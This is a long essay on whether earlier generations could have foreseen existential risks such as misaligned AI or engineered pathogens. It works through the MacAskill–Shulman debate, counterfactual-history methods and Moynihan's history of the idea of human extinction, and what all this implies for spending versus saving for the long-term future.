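# Could earlier generations have foreseen later existential risks? How to judge, and what it implies for acting or saving

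## The dispute over what people in the past could have known

A few dangers could kill every human being or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Most people would name nuclear war, but many researchers now worry more about engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Philosophers disagree about whether earlier generations could have foreseen such dangers. The answer matters to anyone who wants to protect the distant future, because they can either spend money now on reducing whatever risks currently look greatest or save it for better-informed successors to spend. How well people in 1600, 1920 or 1970 could have spent their money is some of the best evidence on that choice.

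The question took its present form in 2019, in an online exchange between William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, and Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk. Both used a few terms without explaining them.

### Existential risk, longtermism and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be such a loss, even if few people died. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

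People who study existential risk tend to think that natural dangers are a small part of the total. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, puts the yearly risk from an asteroid collision at about one in a hundred million. He also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the total existential risk this century at about one in six, with almost two-thirds of it coming from AI systems that are far more capable than people and have goals that conflict with human ones. Ord's number is a personal judgement that no existing data could confirm. But if it is even roughly right, the most important dangers are ones that somebody had to imagine before anybody could build them, so the dispute about foresight is mostly about technology.

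A longtermist holds that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most, or at least a great deal. Sheer numbers drive the view. The Earth should stay habitable for something like a billion years, MacAskill notes, and even if only a billion people lived in each century, 10,000 trillion people would be still to come. Settling other star systems would push the figure far higher. If those people count morally, an event that stops all of them from existing is worse than almost anything else that could happen. (Not everyone grants the "if".)

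To make decisions about stakes like these, longtermists use expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and add up the results. In one of MacAskill's illustrations, someone can spend money on an option worth 1 unit of good or pass it to a person in the future. If that person has an even chance of a best option worth 2 units, and otherwise has one worth 0.5, passing the money on has an expected value of 1.25 and is better than spending it now. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the expected value drops to 0.65 and the present owner should spend the money.

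With existential risk, the changes in probability are tiny and the values at stake are enormous. On the estimate of 10,000 trillion future people, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives in expectation. MacAskill himself lists how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value among unsolved problems, so someone can accept this kind of multiplication for ordinary choices and still feel uneasy about it here.

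### The exchange of 2019 and the revision

The idea under debate came from Derek Parfit, a British philosopher who did much to start the modern study of what we owe to future generations. In 1984 he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in 2011 he wrote that we live "during the hinge of history". In print he asserted this without developing it. MacAskill set out to test it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with one's time and money. Leo and Pablo date the post to 3 September 2019 in *Hinge of history*, an entry in the forum's wiki.

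MacAskill argued against the idea that ours is the most influential time. Part of his case was that if people in the past were badly placed to help the long-run future because they knew so little, and knowledge keeps growing, then people in the future will probably be better placed than we are, and it may be worth saving for them. As part of this argument, he claimed that a longtermist altruist only a few decades ago would not have thought of the risks from AI or from synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms, which could include new pathogens).

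Shulman and other commenters disputed the claim. Scientists had written about both dangers before 1980. MacAskill replied that he had put the claim too strongly and was probably wrong.

He then reworked the post. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, published the new version as a working paper in September 2020, and Oxford University Press published it in 2022 as a chapter in a book on Parfit's legacy. MacAskill names Shulman there among the people who influenced it most. Looking back to 1970 and 1920, MacAskill now writes that possible existential risks from new technology "were knowable at those times", and that the case for our being better placed is less clear over these spans than over centuries. He supports this with a footnote about how pioneers of computer science such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good had identified possible risks from AI. This is decent evidence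 about 1970 but no evidence about 1920, when Turing was still a child, and MacAskill gives no other example for the earlier date.

MacAskill still concludes that people in 1920 and 1970 were worse placed than we are to do good. He writes that people decades ago could do little about misaligned AI or synthetic biology. They also knew less science. Researchers developed the idea of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and chills the planet, only in the 1980s. They reached a consensus on human-caused climate change between the 1970s and the 1990s, and learned how well deep learning works as a route to AI only in the past decade or so. People's understanding of ethics had gaps too. Population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may never exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book, and MacAskill finds it hard to believe that anyone without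 that work would have reliably put existential risk ahead of other good causes.

These reasons are not equally strong. The point about population ethics is a good one if the question is what a typical philanthropist would have done in 1970. It applies much less to the person in MacAskill's original claim, who was already a longtermist and so needed no persuading that the far future counts. The point that there was little to do is stronger, but MacAskill gives it half a sentence.

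The change in his view is also easy to overstate. His 2019 claim was about what an altruist *would* have thought of, while the chapter's claim is about what was *knowable*. Both could be true, because a danger can be described in publicly available writing that nearly everyone who might have cared about it never reads.

### Influentialness

To compare 1970 with today, MacAskill uses a measure he calls the influentialness of a time, which is the expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it. He borrows the structure from a model by Philip Trammell, who works on the best timing for philanthropy. In that model, the good a donor does at a given moment depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly extra spending loses its effect, and a scale factor for the opportunities of the moment. Influentialness is this scale factor, so two donors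 who spend the same sum equally well, one in a quiet century and one just before a decisive invention, do different amounts of good.

Influence has to be judged for a particular person at a particular time. MacAskill points out that a poor farmer in the Central African Republic today may be living at an extraordinary moment and yet have no access to the opportunities that make it extraordinary.

Influentialness, in MacAskill's sense, depends partly on knowledge. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who had a chance to shape the entire future of the human race but did not know it and had no way of finding out. He calls that moment pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer could not have turned any resources into a large amount of expected good. In another of his cases, a person in 1910 knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the opportunity to talk him out of politics, but let it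 pass. That person counts as highly influential despite having changed nothing. Without the knowledge, the same person would not have been influential, even with exactly the same power over events.

On MacAskill's definition, nobody can say how influential 1970 was without first saying what a person in 1970 could have found out. This is why a remark about what altruists of the 1970s would have thought of was worth arguing over.

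He also shows how to calculate what better judgment is worth. Suppose a correct choice about how to spend a unit of resources is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing. If you have a 60% chance of choosing correctly and someone else has an 80% chance, it is worth giving up as much as 0.2 of a unit of value to hand the resources to them. If the first person is an altruist in 1970 and the second is someone alive today, the dispute is about the size of the gap between the two percentages. The gap is small if a careful reader in 1970 could have learned most of what mattered.

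The definition uses the judge's own probabilities, which affects any verdict on the past. When MacAskill asks how much good a person in 1920 could expect to do, he means how much we would expect them to do, allowing for the chance that they would have chosen badly. That makes sense for deciding whom to trust with money. It is riskier as a way of doing history, since we already know which warnings later generations took seriously.

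The other detail is that MacAskill counts using time to increase the number of impartial altruists as investing rather than spending, just like putting money in a fund. For someone who worried about AI in 1970, finding and persuading like-minded people may well have been the most promising thing to do. By his definition, some of that effort would not count toward how influential 1970 was. So even if 1970 was not very influential, it doesn't follow that an altruist living then had nothing worth doing.

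### Conceivable, accessible, actionable

"They could not have known" can mean at least three things, and the 2019 exchange is easier to follow with the three pulled apart.

One version of the claim is that nobody could have conceived of the danger. This is the easiest version to refute, because one counterexample is enough. If Turing or Good described a risk from thinking machines, then people of their time could conceive of one. But the refutation proves little, since a remark in a lecture shows only that one exceptional person, working at the centre of the subject, thought of the risk.

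Another is that a reasonable search would not have found it. To judge this, we imagine an altruist living in the period (a *counterfactual person*, since no such person need have existed) and ask what they would have found if they had looked for threats to humanity's future. A concern is *accessible* if this person could have found and understood it with a stated amount of searching. A weekend would have been enough to find an idea that had reached the newspapers, but finding one in a single technical report may have required years of searching and knowing which experts to ask. MacAskill uses the word "knowable" without saying how much effort he has in mind, and the footnote about Turing and Good, taken alone, shows only that the danger was conceivable.

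The remaining version is that knowing would have made no difference, because nobody could have done anything useful. MacAskill argues this about asteroids and supervolcanoes in 1600, which people then did not know about and could not have stopped if they had. He argues the same about AI in 1970. This claim is about whether people had the tools, institutions and willing collaborators to act, so early writings about a danger do not refute it.

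People may be able to detect a danger before they can act on it, as an astronomer with a good telescope but no rockets could detect an asteroid. The hunter-gatherer has the reverse problem, because an action would work but he has no way to learn that it would. MacAskill gives a milder example of this problem from the history of aid. Supporting smallpox eradication was enormously cost-effective in the 1970s, but he doubts that a donor at the time could have picked it out in advance, given how many aid projects failed. The World Health Organization was already running the campaign, so the option was easy to see, but nobody could be sure that it would turn out so much better than the alternatives.

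The right advice depends on the answer. Suppose a wealthy altruist in 1970 wanted to do good with her money. If no reasonable search would have revealed the danger from AI, she could not have directed money at it, and the most she could have done for that cause was to save and hope that her heirs would know more. If she could have found the danger but had nothing useful to fund, saving again looks attractive, and it would have been more useful than in the first case because she could have told her heirs what the money was for. Only if she could have both found the danger and done something about it would she have had to weigh the good from spending at once against the good the invested money would do later.

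That is a high bar when money has a long time to grow. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's chapter, one dollar growing by 5% a year becomes $17,000 after two centuries. MacAskill therefore limits his claim that earlier generations were less influential to direct spending. A merchant in 1600 might have achieved almost nothing by spending on the far future himself, but a great deal by investing for it, if the fortune had survived.

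The answers also matter to people deciding today whether to act or wait. If ignorance held back the altruist of 1970, we are probably ignorant of important things too, and the growth of knowledge is a reason to wait. If she could have known and lacked only the means to act, her case is less informative about the value of waiting to learn more, and is instead a reason to look at what can be done now about the dangers we have already found.

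## Whom to imagine in the past

In the 2019 exchange, Shulman pointed out that no longtermist movement existed in 1600, 1920 or 1960. Nobody was following a longtermist strategy, so the actual returns on every such strategy were zero, and we can't look up how well one would have worked. To say what a longtermist could have achieved in 1960, we have to imagine that at least a minimal version of longtermism existed then. Shulman warned that what we include in that version will affect the result.

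More archival research can't solve this insertion problem. Two historians could agree about every document written before 1960 and still disagree about whether an altruist in that year could have known of some danger, because one imagines a schoolteacher with a library card and the other imagines a foundation with forty researchers.

In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the post that opened the exchange, MacAskill first defined one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living then, provided the altruist spends it on direct work. This definition inserts a longtermist altruist into every period being compared. The definition in the later chapter has no such altruist, and MacAskill argues there that influentialness has grown over the centuries for "comparable people". His main example is a well-educated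 European in 1600, who has the morals of that time and is not a longtermist. The change matters because he names moral progress as the most important reason for preferring our time to 1600, and moral progress gives us much less of an advantage over someone who already has modern values.

### Five people to put there

The least generous choice is to imagine a typical educated person of the period, with only the schooling, books and morals of the time. This person would have to work out alone that humanity might have a very long future, that the people in it matter, that something threatens them and that something can be done about it. Nearly everyone in every period, including ours, misses at least one of these, so imagining this person shows how common an idea was but little about whether anyone could have reached it.

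MacAskill's 2019 claim is about a lone altruist with modern values but only the knowledge of the period, who already wants to protect the long-run future and has to find out what threatens it. Those values are hard to separate from modern knowledge, though. Caring about the far future is a value, but the belief that the future will be long rests on astronomy and geology, and MacAskill thinks nobody in 1600 could have known it. This problem had mostly gone by the 1950s, when a reader could learn from a popular astronomy book that the sun had billions of years left. Even so, MacAskill said he had no good sense of how likely he would have been to settle on AI as the danger to work on if he had lived in the 1950s.

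Shulman next suggested comparing someone who specialises in moral reform now, and has unusual knowledge, with a past counterpart who was similarly placed in their own time. The suggestion came from his reply to MacAskill, who had denied that anyone in 1600 could have known that supporting science and the Enlightenment was a good way to influence the long-run future. Shulman asked whether longtermism is accessible *today*. He called it the philosophy of a narrow circle, as Baconian science (the programme of organised experiment named after Francis Bacon) and the beginnings of a culture of progress were in 1600.

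If "accessible" means accessible to a typical person, longtermism isn't accessible even now, and we can't claim much of an advantage over our ancestors. If we count ideas that were accessible to an Oxford philosopher in 2019, we also have to count those that were accessible to someone like Bacon. Unusual people are also the ones who matter for the measure because, as Shulman pointed out, one more longtermist would add very little in a world where everyone had the right values and knew how to act on them.

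The counterpart comes with a rare position and no modern ideas. They would have some advanced concern of their own age and would have to get from there to the survival of humanity unaided. But which narrow circle do we pick? Every period has plenty of them, and most are wrong about most things. If we choose Bacon's because science turned out to matter, our knowledge of the outcome has done part of the counterpart's searching. A fair test would take every circle of similar learning and seriousness, alchemists and end-times preachers included, and ask how many were onto something. (Longtermists could turn out to be one of the circles that weren't.)

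An organised movement that catalogues dangers would have shared aims, money and many members. One member could read up on germ warfare while another talked to computer engineers. They would still have to discover the dangers and rank them. Shulman thought such a movement would have found both AI and engineered plagues, and could have worked on them. Another commenter guessed it would have spread its effort more evenly across the dangers, put more into nuclear weapons than today's movement does, and worried a great deal about totalitarian governments that might last forever.

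A movement also changes what we are trying to measure. Influentialness is about an *extra* unit of resources, and a bigger movement will already have taken more of the best opportunities. Shulman used the movement to argue that people could have found the dangers. Elsewhere in the exchange, he argued that 1960 was plausibly a much better time than ours for one more altruist, partly because so few people were working on the relevant problems. Both claims may be right, but they can describe the same imagined 1960 only if the movement in it is small. A dozen people with a modest budget might fit both claims. A large foundation would find more of the dangers, but it would also leave fewer good opportunities for the next donor.

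The last candidate is a person who is also given modern probability and population ethics, including the ethical tools that MacAskill thought people lacked before Parfit's 1984 book. This person can weigh a small chance of losing the whole future against a certain benefit now, and only has to find the danger. For someone in the 1950s, the new knowledge is mostly the ethics, since probability theory was already centuries old. It is easy to give this person too much. Parfit's book also includes his claim about how much the next few centuries matter, so someone who had it in 1955 would start close to the conclusion we wanted to test whether they could reach.

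### The choice we face ourselves

MacAskill agreed that the counterfactual was tricky to construct. He wanted it to stay as close as possible to a choice altruists really face about how much to spend now and how much to pass on to future altruists. He also thought that imagining a longtermist in the past made his own case harder to argue, because he would be less inclined to give money to someone in the past who might not be a longtermist. He would have a further reason to pass the money forward if longtermism might be wrong and a later recipient might recognise this. He made exceptions for the view that morality depends only on each person's own attitudes, and for the chance that later generations' morals go astray.

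He is right that imagining someone certain to be a longtermist is generous compared with imagining a typical educated person. But the generosity is about values, and Shulman's objection was mostly about knowledge. On knowledge, the assumption is ungenerous, because it imagines a lone altruist who has to do all the reading rather than an organised movement.

The choice between acting now and saving also counts against imagining a typical person. A donor who invests for the year 2125 would write a trust deed, choose trustees and tell them to choose successors with the same aims, rather than leave the money to an average educated resident of that year. MacAskill himself describes the plan as passing resources to younger people who share our values. The person to imagine in the past is therefore someone a careful donor would have picked, either the lone altruist or the specialist.

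MacAskill accepts that the influence of people in the past makes no direct difference to what we should do, since we can't send them money. He considers them because a past trend in influence is evidence about the future, and the trend is informative only if we compare the same kind of person at its start and end.

The choice of whom to imagine can change how valuable waiting looks, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a specialist had a 30% chance of spending a unit of money well on humanity's survival in 1955 and has a 45% chance today, while a typical educated person had a 1% chance then and has a 2% chance now. The specialist's chance has grown by half. Today's specialist has 45 times the chance of the typical person of 1955, but a factor of 30 comes from swapping the person and only a factor of 1.5 from the passage of time. If a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one nothing, the specialist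 of 1955 should give up at most 0.15 in expected value to leave the money to a specialist today. The mismatched comparison puts that limit at 0.44, which makes waiting look almost three times as valuable as it is.

### Rules for changing the past

Historians and political scientists have argued for decades about which changes to the past are worth imagining. In an influential attempt at rules, Tetlock and Belkin (1996), in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, proposed six criteria, which the philosopher Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, goes through one at a time:

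- Specify exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow from it.
- Connect the two by principles that are consistent with each other and with the change.
- Alter as few well-established historical facts as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule).
- Keep the connecting principles consistent with well-established theory.
- Keep them consistent with well-established statistical generalisations.
- Draw testable implications from those principles and check them against other evidence.

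The minimal-rewrite rule goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow 2000), his reason was that the more we change people's values, goals and surroundings, the harder their behaviour is to predict. The rule favours imagining a lone altruist, since giving one person unusual values leaves nearly everything else in 1955 unchanged. A movement needs founders, recruits and donors, but how much we must change to imagine one depends on the date. In 1955 some scientists already opposed nuclear weapons out of concern for humanity's prospects, and many of them, Shulman noted, also worried about germ warfare. Having some of them draw up a general list of dangers would be a small change, but a movement in 1600 would require a larger one because nobody then was as close to making such a list.

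Lebow points out that the nature of the changes matters more than their number. Giving one person modern population ethics is a single change, but it gives them the results of a debate that philosophers had barely begun. He also asks what else would have to be true for a change to happen. Some historians have argued that public health measures could have greatly reduced deaths from the Black Death in the fourteenth century. To adopt them, towns would have had to understand that human action could affect the spread of disease and have the power to restrict trade against merchants' wishes. Lebow finds both conditions unrealistic for the period. A longtermist who worries about thinking machines in 1955 passes this kind of test more easily, because computers existed and scientists were openly discussing whether they could think.

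The minimal-rewrite rule is of limited use here, because nobody in the exchange claims that a longtermist movement was likely in 1955, only that it would have found certain things if it had existed. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched change can still support a true and useful counterfactual. In practice, though, we may have no comparable cases to judge it by. That is a reason to trust estimates about a 1955 movement more than estimates about a 1600 one, but not to discard either.

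An insertion can also fail the demand for consistency. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that America would have grown nearly as fast without railroads, partly because people would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. In a dispute that Lebow and Virmajoki both discuss, the philosopher Jon Elster objected that a society able to build cars that early would have built railroads as well. Similarly, if we suppose that philosophy had advanced fast enough to produce population ethics by 1955, we would have to explain why it didn't also produce a field of AI safety early. Virmajoki answers this sort of objection by changing only one thing and keeping our theories of how the world works. For example, if his breakfast had no oatmeal because nobody went shopping, there would probably be no bread either, but to learn what he would eat without oatmeal, we remove the oatmeal and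 leave the bread.

Lebow thinks surgical changes to history are "no more realistic than surgical air strikes". If Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, he might have bombed the Soviet missiles in Cuba instead of blockading the island, as John F. Kennedy did. But Nixon would probably also have sent American forces to rescue the failing invasion of Cuba in 1961, and if that had brought down Fidel Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to put missiles in.

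Each of them is right about a different part of our problem. We should hold the libraries and laboratories of 1955 fixed and add only the reader when we ask what was accessible then. But if we also want to know what the reader could have achieved, we have to let the reader's actions change later events. A successful movement founded in 1955 would be more than sixty years old by 2019, with its own professors and perhaps its own treaties, so 2019 would no longer be the "today" we meant to compare with 1955.

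The criteria of consistency with theory and statistics help less, because history has few established laws. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought would therefore favour the counterfactuals that support it. The 2019 exchange may be an example, since imagining a typical person in the past suits the view that influence grows with time, while imagining a well-staffed movement suits the view that it doesn't. The best protection against this bias is Tetlock and Belkin's requirement that counterfactuals have testable implications. If a movement would have found a danger, then real people of the period who tried to list threats to humanity should have found it at least sometimes, and we can check whether they did.

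Part of Lebow's advice also applies here. A chain of five steps, each with an even chance, succeeds only about 3% of the time. To act on the danger from machines, a 1955 movement would have to come across the idea, take it seriously, rank it highly, think of something useful to do and then do it. The movement could be unlikely to follow that exact path but still likely to do something useful about *some* real danger, so we should say in advance which of the two probabilities we are estimating.

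The historian Niall Ferguson proposed a much stricter rule in *Virtual History*, a 1997 essay collection he edited. Under his rule, we should treat an alternative as plausible only if documents from the time show that people considered it. *The virtual past master*, an interview with Ferguson in Times Higher Education, calls this the "one inviolable rule" of counterfactual history. According to *Ferguson 1999*, a set of reading notes on the book, he wanted a middle way between a single fixed past and an unmanageable infinity of possible ones.

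Ferguson's rule is useful for deciding which dangers people could have foreseen. It admits any danger that somebody at the time wrote down as a serious possibility, and it keeps us from crediting people in 1955 with thoughts that we had later. But it is nearly useless for deciding which people to imagine. Unless we find a document in which someone of the period considers founding a longtermist movement, the rule excludes the movement, and with it most of the question. The rule also treats the lack of a record as proof that nobody could have foreseen a danger, though anyone who put two published facts together may have been able to.

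Lebow calls the rule a straitjacket. It limits us to people who left written records and felt safe enough to write down what they thought, and it excludes accidents and impulses. In our case, it would miss anything that weapons scientists were forbidden to publish. Historians also seem to find the rule hard to follow. In *Potential outcomes, causal inference, and virtual history* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman credits Ferguson and most of his contributors with following it fairly rigorously, but Lebow thinks some of the best chapters sensibly ignore it. He adds that Ferguson himself broke it in a later book by imagining a much larger German army in 1914, a plan the German chancellor had never seriously considered.

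The most workable approach is to relax Ferguson's rule for the altruist and keep it for the evidence. We assume the altruist existed, specify exactly what they bring with them, and let them learn only what someone had written or said by the date in question. This still underestimates a very good searcher, who might have had a new idea, but at least we know the direction of the error.

### Machine intelligence in 1955

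One example is the danger that machines might outthink people and escape their control. By 1955 Turing had publicly raised the possibility, and stories about rebellious machines were familiar, but Good's best-known paper on the subject did not appear until 1965. The verdicts below are judgements about whether each person could have come to see this as a danger to humanity's whole future.

| Person in 1955 | Comes with | Must find alone | Was the danger accessible? |
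|---|---|---|---|
| Typical educated person | Ordinary schooling and morals | Concern for the far future, the danger, its importance | As a story, yes; as a serious concern, almost never |
| Lone altruist | Modern values | The danger and its importance | Possibly, depending on how widely they read |
| Specialist counterpart | A position as rare as a longtermist's today | A route from their own concerns to this one | Probably, if their circle included computer scientists |
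| Organised movement | Shared aims, money, many readers | The danger and its rank among others | Very probably on the list, probably not at the top |
| Person with modern probability and population ethics | Modern values and the tools to weigh small chances | The danger | No easier to find than for the lone altruist, but easier to take seriously |

MacAskill originally claimed that an altruist of the time would not have thought of the risk. That is true of the typical person but probably not of the movement. For the lone altruist he had in mind, it depends on how much searching we assume. Population ethics helps only after the person has found the danger, for example by reading Turing, when it gives them a reason to take seriously a disaster that might be a century away.

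The specialist's verdict varies most with the choice of individual. A moral reformer in 1955 who worked on prisons or the death penalty might never have met a computer scientist. But John von Neumann helped design both early computers and nuclear weapons, and Shulman lists him among the pioneers who discussed the possibility of machine intelligence and global disaster. Someone like him could have learned of the danger with hardly any search. The smallest change to history that produces a well-informed longtermist in 1955 may be to keep von Neumann's knowledge as it was and change only what he most wanted to do with it.

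## An educated European in 1600

It is hard to argue that people in 1600 were well placed to help the long-run future. Nobody had yet written seriously about engineered plagues, or about thinking machines as Turing later would. MacAskill finds it relatively clear that a well-educated European in 1600 should have passed any charitable money on to us, and he gives three reasons.

One is that people could do so little about the natural dangers of the time. In a footnote, MacAskill allows that shaping the values of the time, perhaps through religious institutions, may be an exception. This exception is bigger than its place in a footnote suggests. The Jesuit order was sixty years old in 1600 and still runs universities today, so a donor who had moved such an order towards religious tolerance might have affected a great many people. But MacAskill's European has the morals of 1600 and would more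 likely have paid to make those morals last.

Another ground is bad science. Educated people in 1600 believed that the sun went round the Earth, that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium, that piles of straw produced mice and that a murdered body would bleed when the murderer came near. MacAskill takes these examples from the historian David Wootton. Most of these errors have no bearing on how to spend money for posterity. Francis Bacon shared some of them, rejecting Copernicus's astronomy and accepting that small creatures could arise from rotting matter, and was still right about the value of organised experiment. It was more damaging that people didn't know how long the future might be.

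The last reason is moral progress. Europeans in 1600 thought that women and people of other races and religions counted for less than Christian men, saw slavery and steep social hierarchy as natural, and celebrated the torture of heretics. Someone with those views would have had priorities we would reject, though this doesn't apply to a lone altruist with modern values.

### Why extinction was hard to think of

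Even with modern values, someone in 1600 would have struggled with the idea that humanity could die out. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, writes that this idea "did not, and could not, exist until a few centuries ago". He attributes this to an assumption that historians call the principle of plenitude.

He explains the principle in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, a podcast interview. In its simplest form, the principle is that whatever can happen will happen. A stronger form adds that it will happen repeatedly. Both forms rely on a harmless-sounding definition of possibility, that a thing is possible if it sometimes happens.

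The definition rules out permanent extinction if the world has always existed, as Aristotle thought. If species could vanish for good, they would have done so already in an infinite past. The world is still full of species, so they can't. By the same reasoning, humans exist now, so they are possible, so they will exist again after any gap, however long. Someone who believes this can accept that a catastrophe of any size could happen without thinking the loss would be permanent.

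Moynihan's most useful example is the Roman poet Lucretius, who believed in neither providence nor an afterlife and wrote that the world was ageing and would one day fall apart. But Lucretius also wrote that no kind of creature has a last member and that other worlds contain other peoples. Moynihan concludes that religion was not the main obstacle, since people who had rejected most of it still thought nothing could be lost for good.

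Christians had their own version, in which God had made creation as good as it could be, so a loss in one place had to be balanced by a gain elsewhere. The new astronomy of Copernicus, which moved the Earth from the centre of things, fitted plenitude very well. If the stars were suns, they presumably had planets, and it would have been a waste for God to leave them empty. Giordano Bruno, whom the Roman authorities burned as a heretic in February 1600, had taught that there were infinitely many inhabited worlds. For the next two centuries, on Moynihan's account, learned people could contemplate the destruction of the Earth calmly, because they were sure that beings like us would carry on elsewhere.

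Moynihan says scholars agree that this was the main way people thought about possibility until the late Middle Ages. But "could not exist" is too strong for 1600. In his timeline, Islamic and Christian philosophers had learned by about 1300 to treat anything that involves no contradiction as possible, whether or not it ever happens. They needed this to explain how God could have made the world differently. Theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a world without any human minds, though they were sure that God would never bring it about. Aristotle, in a logic text that students still read in 1600, says that a cloak could be cut up even though it will in fact wear out first. (Scholars who find plenitude in Aristotle reply that it applies to whole kinds of things, not to individual cloaks.) So a university graduate of 1600 could have described a world with no people in it, but he had no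 reason to think that ours might be that world.

### The end of the world in 1600

He would have heard plenty about the end of the world, though. John Napier, the Scottish mathematician who later invented logarithms, published a book in 1593 in which he calculated from the Book of Revelation that the world would end between 1688 and 1700.

Napier wrote about the religious apocalypse, which is different from human extinction. In an interview with the newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus, Moynihan borrows a term from language teaching and calls the two "false friends", like the German word *Gift*, which means poison. In the Christian story, the world ends when God judges everyone and justice is finally done. The good survives, and nothing people do can change that. In an extinction, the universe carries on for billions of years with nobody in it, and whatever people were trying to achieve stays unfinished.

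The two ideas also call for different behaviour. There was no point in trying to prevent the Last Judgement, and a good Christian wouldn't have wanted to. If Napier was right about the date, the world had only about a hundred years left. A longtermist in 1600 would have had to reject both his arithmetic and the whole practice of working out the world's timetable from scripture, with almost nothing to put in its place.

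### The concepts that were missing

Several ideas that we use without noticing would have helped. Moynihan gives dates for when each of them arrived.

| Idea | What a reader in 1600 had instead | Arrival, on Moynihan's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical probability | Rules of thumb from gambling and trade | Cardano on dice, 1564; Lalande on the chance of a comet striking the Earth, 1773 |
| A very old Earth with a limited future | A world about 6,000 years old, or an eternal one | Buffon's calculations, 1778; scientific consensus on the Earth's great age, 1790s |
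| Extinction of species | Fossils with no agreed explanation | Hooke and Halley, 1680s, as a fringe view; consensus after Cuvier, 1790s |
| Humanity as a single population | Nations, and Christendom | Montesquieu on humanity dying out through infertility, 1721 |
| A universe that is mostly lifeless | Angels in the heavens, or people on other planets | From about 1800 |

Probability is the missing concept that matters most to a longtermist, because without it there is no expected value and no way to weigh a small chance of losing everything. The 1564 date, for Gerolamo Cardano's work on dice, is generous because the work stayed in manuscript until 1663, so almost nobody could have read it in 1600. Most histories start the subject with letters that Pascal and Fermat exchanged in 1654.

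The age of the Earth matters because it suggests how much time might be left. Georges Buffon heated iron balls, timed how quickly they cooled and scaled the result up to the size of the Earth. He estimated that the Earth was about 75,000 years old and would be too cold for life in roughly another 93,000. Both figures are far too low, but nobody in 1600 had estimates like these. Followers of Aristotle believed in an endless future, but they thought everything in it had already happened before.

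Fossils eventually gave people a precedent for extinction. Naturalists in the early 1700s who found unfamiliar shells could say that the animals still lived somewhere on the sea floor. It was harder to argue that mammoths were still alive, although Thomas Jefferson expected into the 1790s that they would be found in unexplored parts of America. Then the anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the bones with those of living animals and persuaded other scientists that species had gone extinct.

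In 1600 the aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, was dying out in a Polish forest. Royal inspectors had counted 38 of them in 1564, and the last one died in 1627. Moynihan's remark that people in earlier centuries had never observed an extinction is therefore not quite right. A very alert reader in 1600 could have asked whether people might die out too, but as far as anyone knows nobody did.

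Having one or two of these ideas was not enough to recognise existential risk. In 1796 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who knew as much about probability as anyone alive, pointed out that the small chance of a comet collision adds up over long periods, but he remained confident that civilisation would recover. If Laplace could overlook the possibility of a permanent loss with two more centuries of science behind him, it is hard to believe that a lone altruist in 1600 would have seen it, even a clever one with the right values.

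### Arguments over the date

Historians disagree about when people became able to conceive of human extinction. Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the subject, puts it later than Moynihan does. Torres argues in Salon (2023) that people had assumed humanity was indestructible since the ancient Greeks, and that its disappearance was still "virtually unthinkable" two centuries ago. In Torres's account, opinion then changed in four abrupt shifts, the first in the mid-nineteenth century and the other three in the past 80 years.

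This is in tension with Moynihan's evidence. He cites Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in the 1770s that our species would disappear for good if the Earth were destroyed, and Mary Shelley, whose 1826 novel *The Last Man* describes a pandemic that kills everybody while nature carries on. Moynihan and Torres may be dating different things. Moynihan is looking for the first people to express the idea, while Torres is more interested in when educated people in general came to feel vulnerable. In the terms used earlier, extinction was conceivable to d'Holbach decades before it was accessible to an ordinary reader.

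A third date comes from *Elites Against Extinction* (2021), Tyler Harper's critical review of Moynihan's book. Harper thinks no text did more than Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to change how English-speaking people thought about human extinction. Darwin presented extinction as an ordinary, gradual process, which people can plan against in a way that they can't with a sudden upheaval. Moynihan thinks almost the opposite, that early evolutionary theory made Victorians complacent. In his view, they expected that only something better would ever replace a species as successful as ours, so they worried more about degeneration than about dying out. Harper fairly criticizes the book, mainly for leaving out the eugenics movement, whose members talked about human extinction a great deal, but this omission has no bearing on 1600.

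Moynihan acknowledges that his method has limits. Most human thoughts left no record, he reads the Greeks in translation, and he covers mainly the Western tradition, though he mentions that Aztec mythology may have included a final end with no new world after it. He compares himself to a palaeontologist because the earliest known record of an idea, like the oldest known fossil of a species, may not be the first. He says he would change his mind if someone in 300 BC turned out to have written about humanity's future with as much insight or detail as Toby Ord, which he admits is a very high bar. A single clear paragraph from the 1590s would be enough to show that the idea of human extinction was conceivable in 1600. But nobody seems to have found one, and Torres and Harper, who disagree with Moynihan about a good deal, would both date the idea later than he does. MacAskill's view of 1600 therefore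 looks right on extinction.

### Could a longtermist have backed science?

Shulman's reply to MacAskill doesn't depend on anyone having thought of extinction. He agreed that a longtermist in 1600 would mostly have "invested", first by building a movement and then, once recruiting returned less than financial assets would, by holding those assets. But he thought this person should also have paid for some direct work, such as helping institutions like science and the Enlightenment to grow. They were small enough for a little money to make a large difference, and he thought they had a fair chance of affecting any decisive moments in the following centuries.

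MacAskill denied that anyone in 1600 could have known this, and Shulman pointed to the small circle around Bacon. Neither quoted Bacon or his contemporaries, whose writings support each side on a different point.

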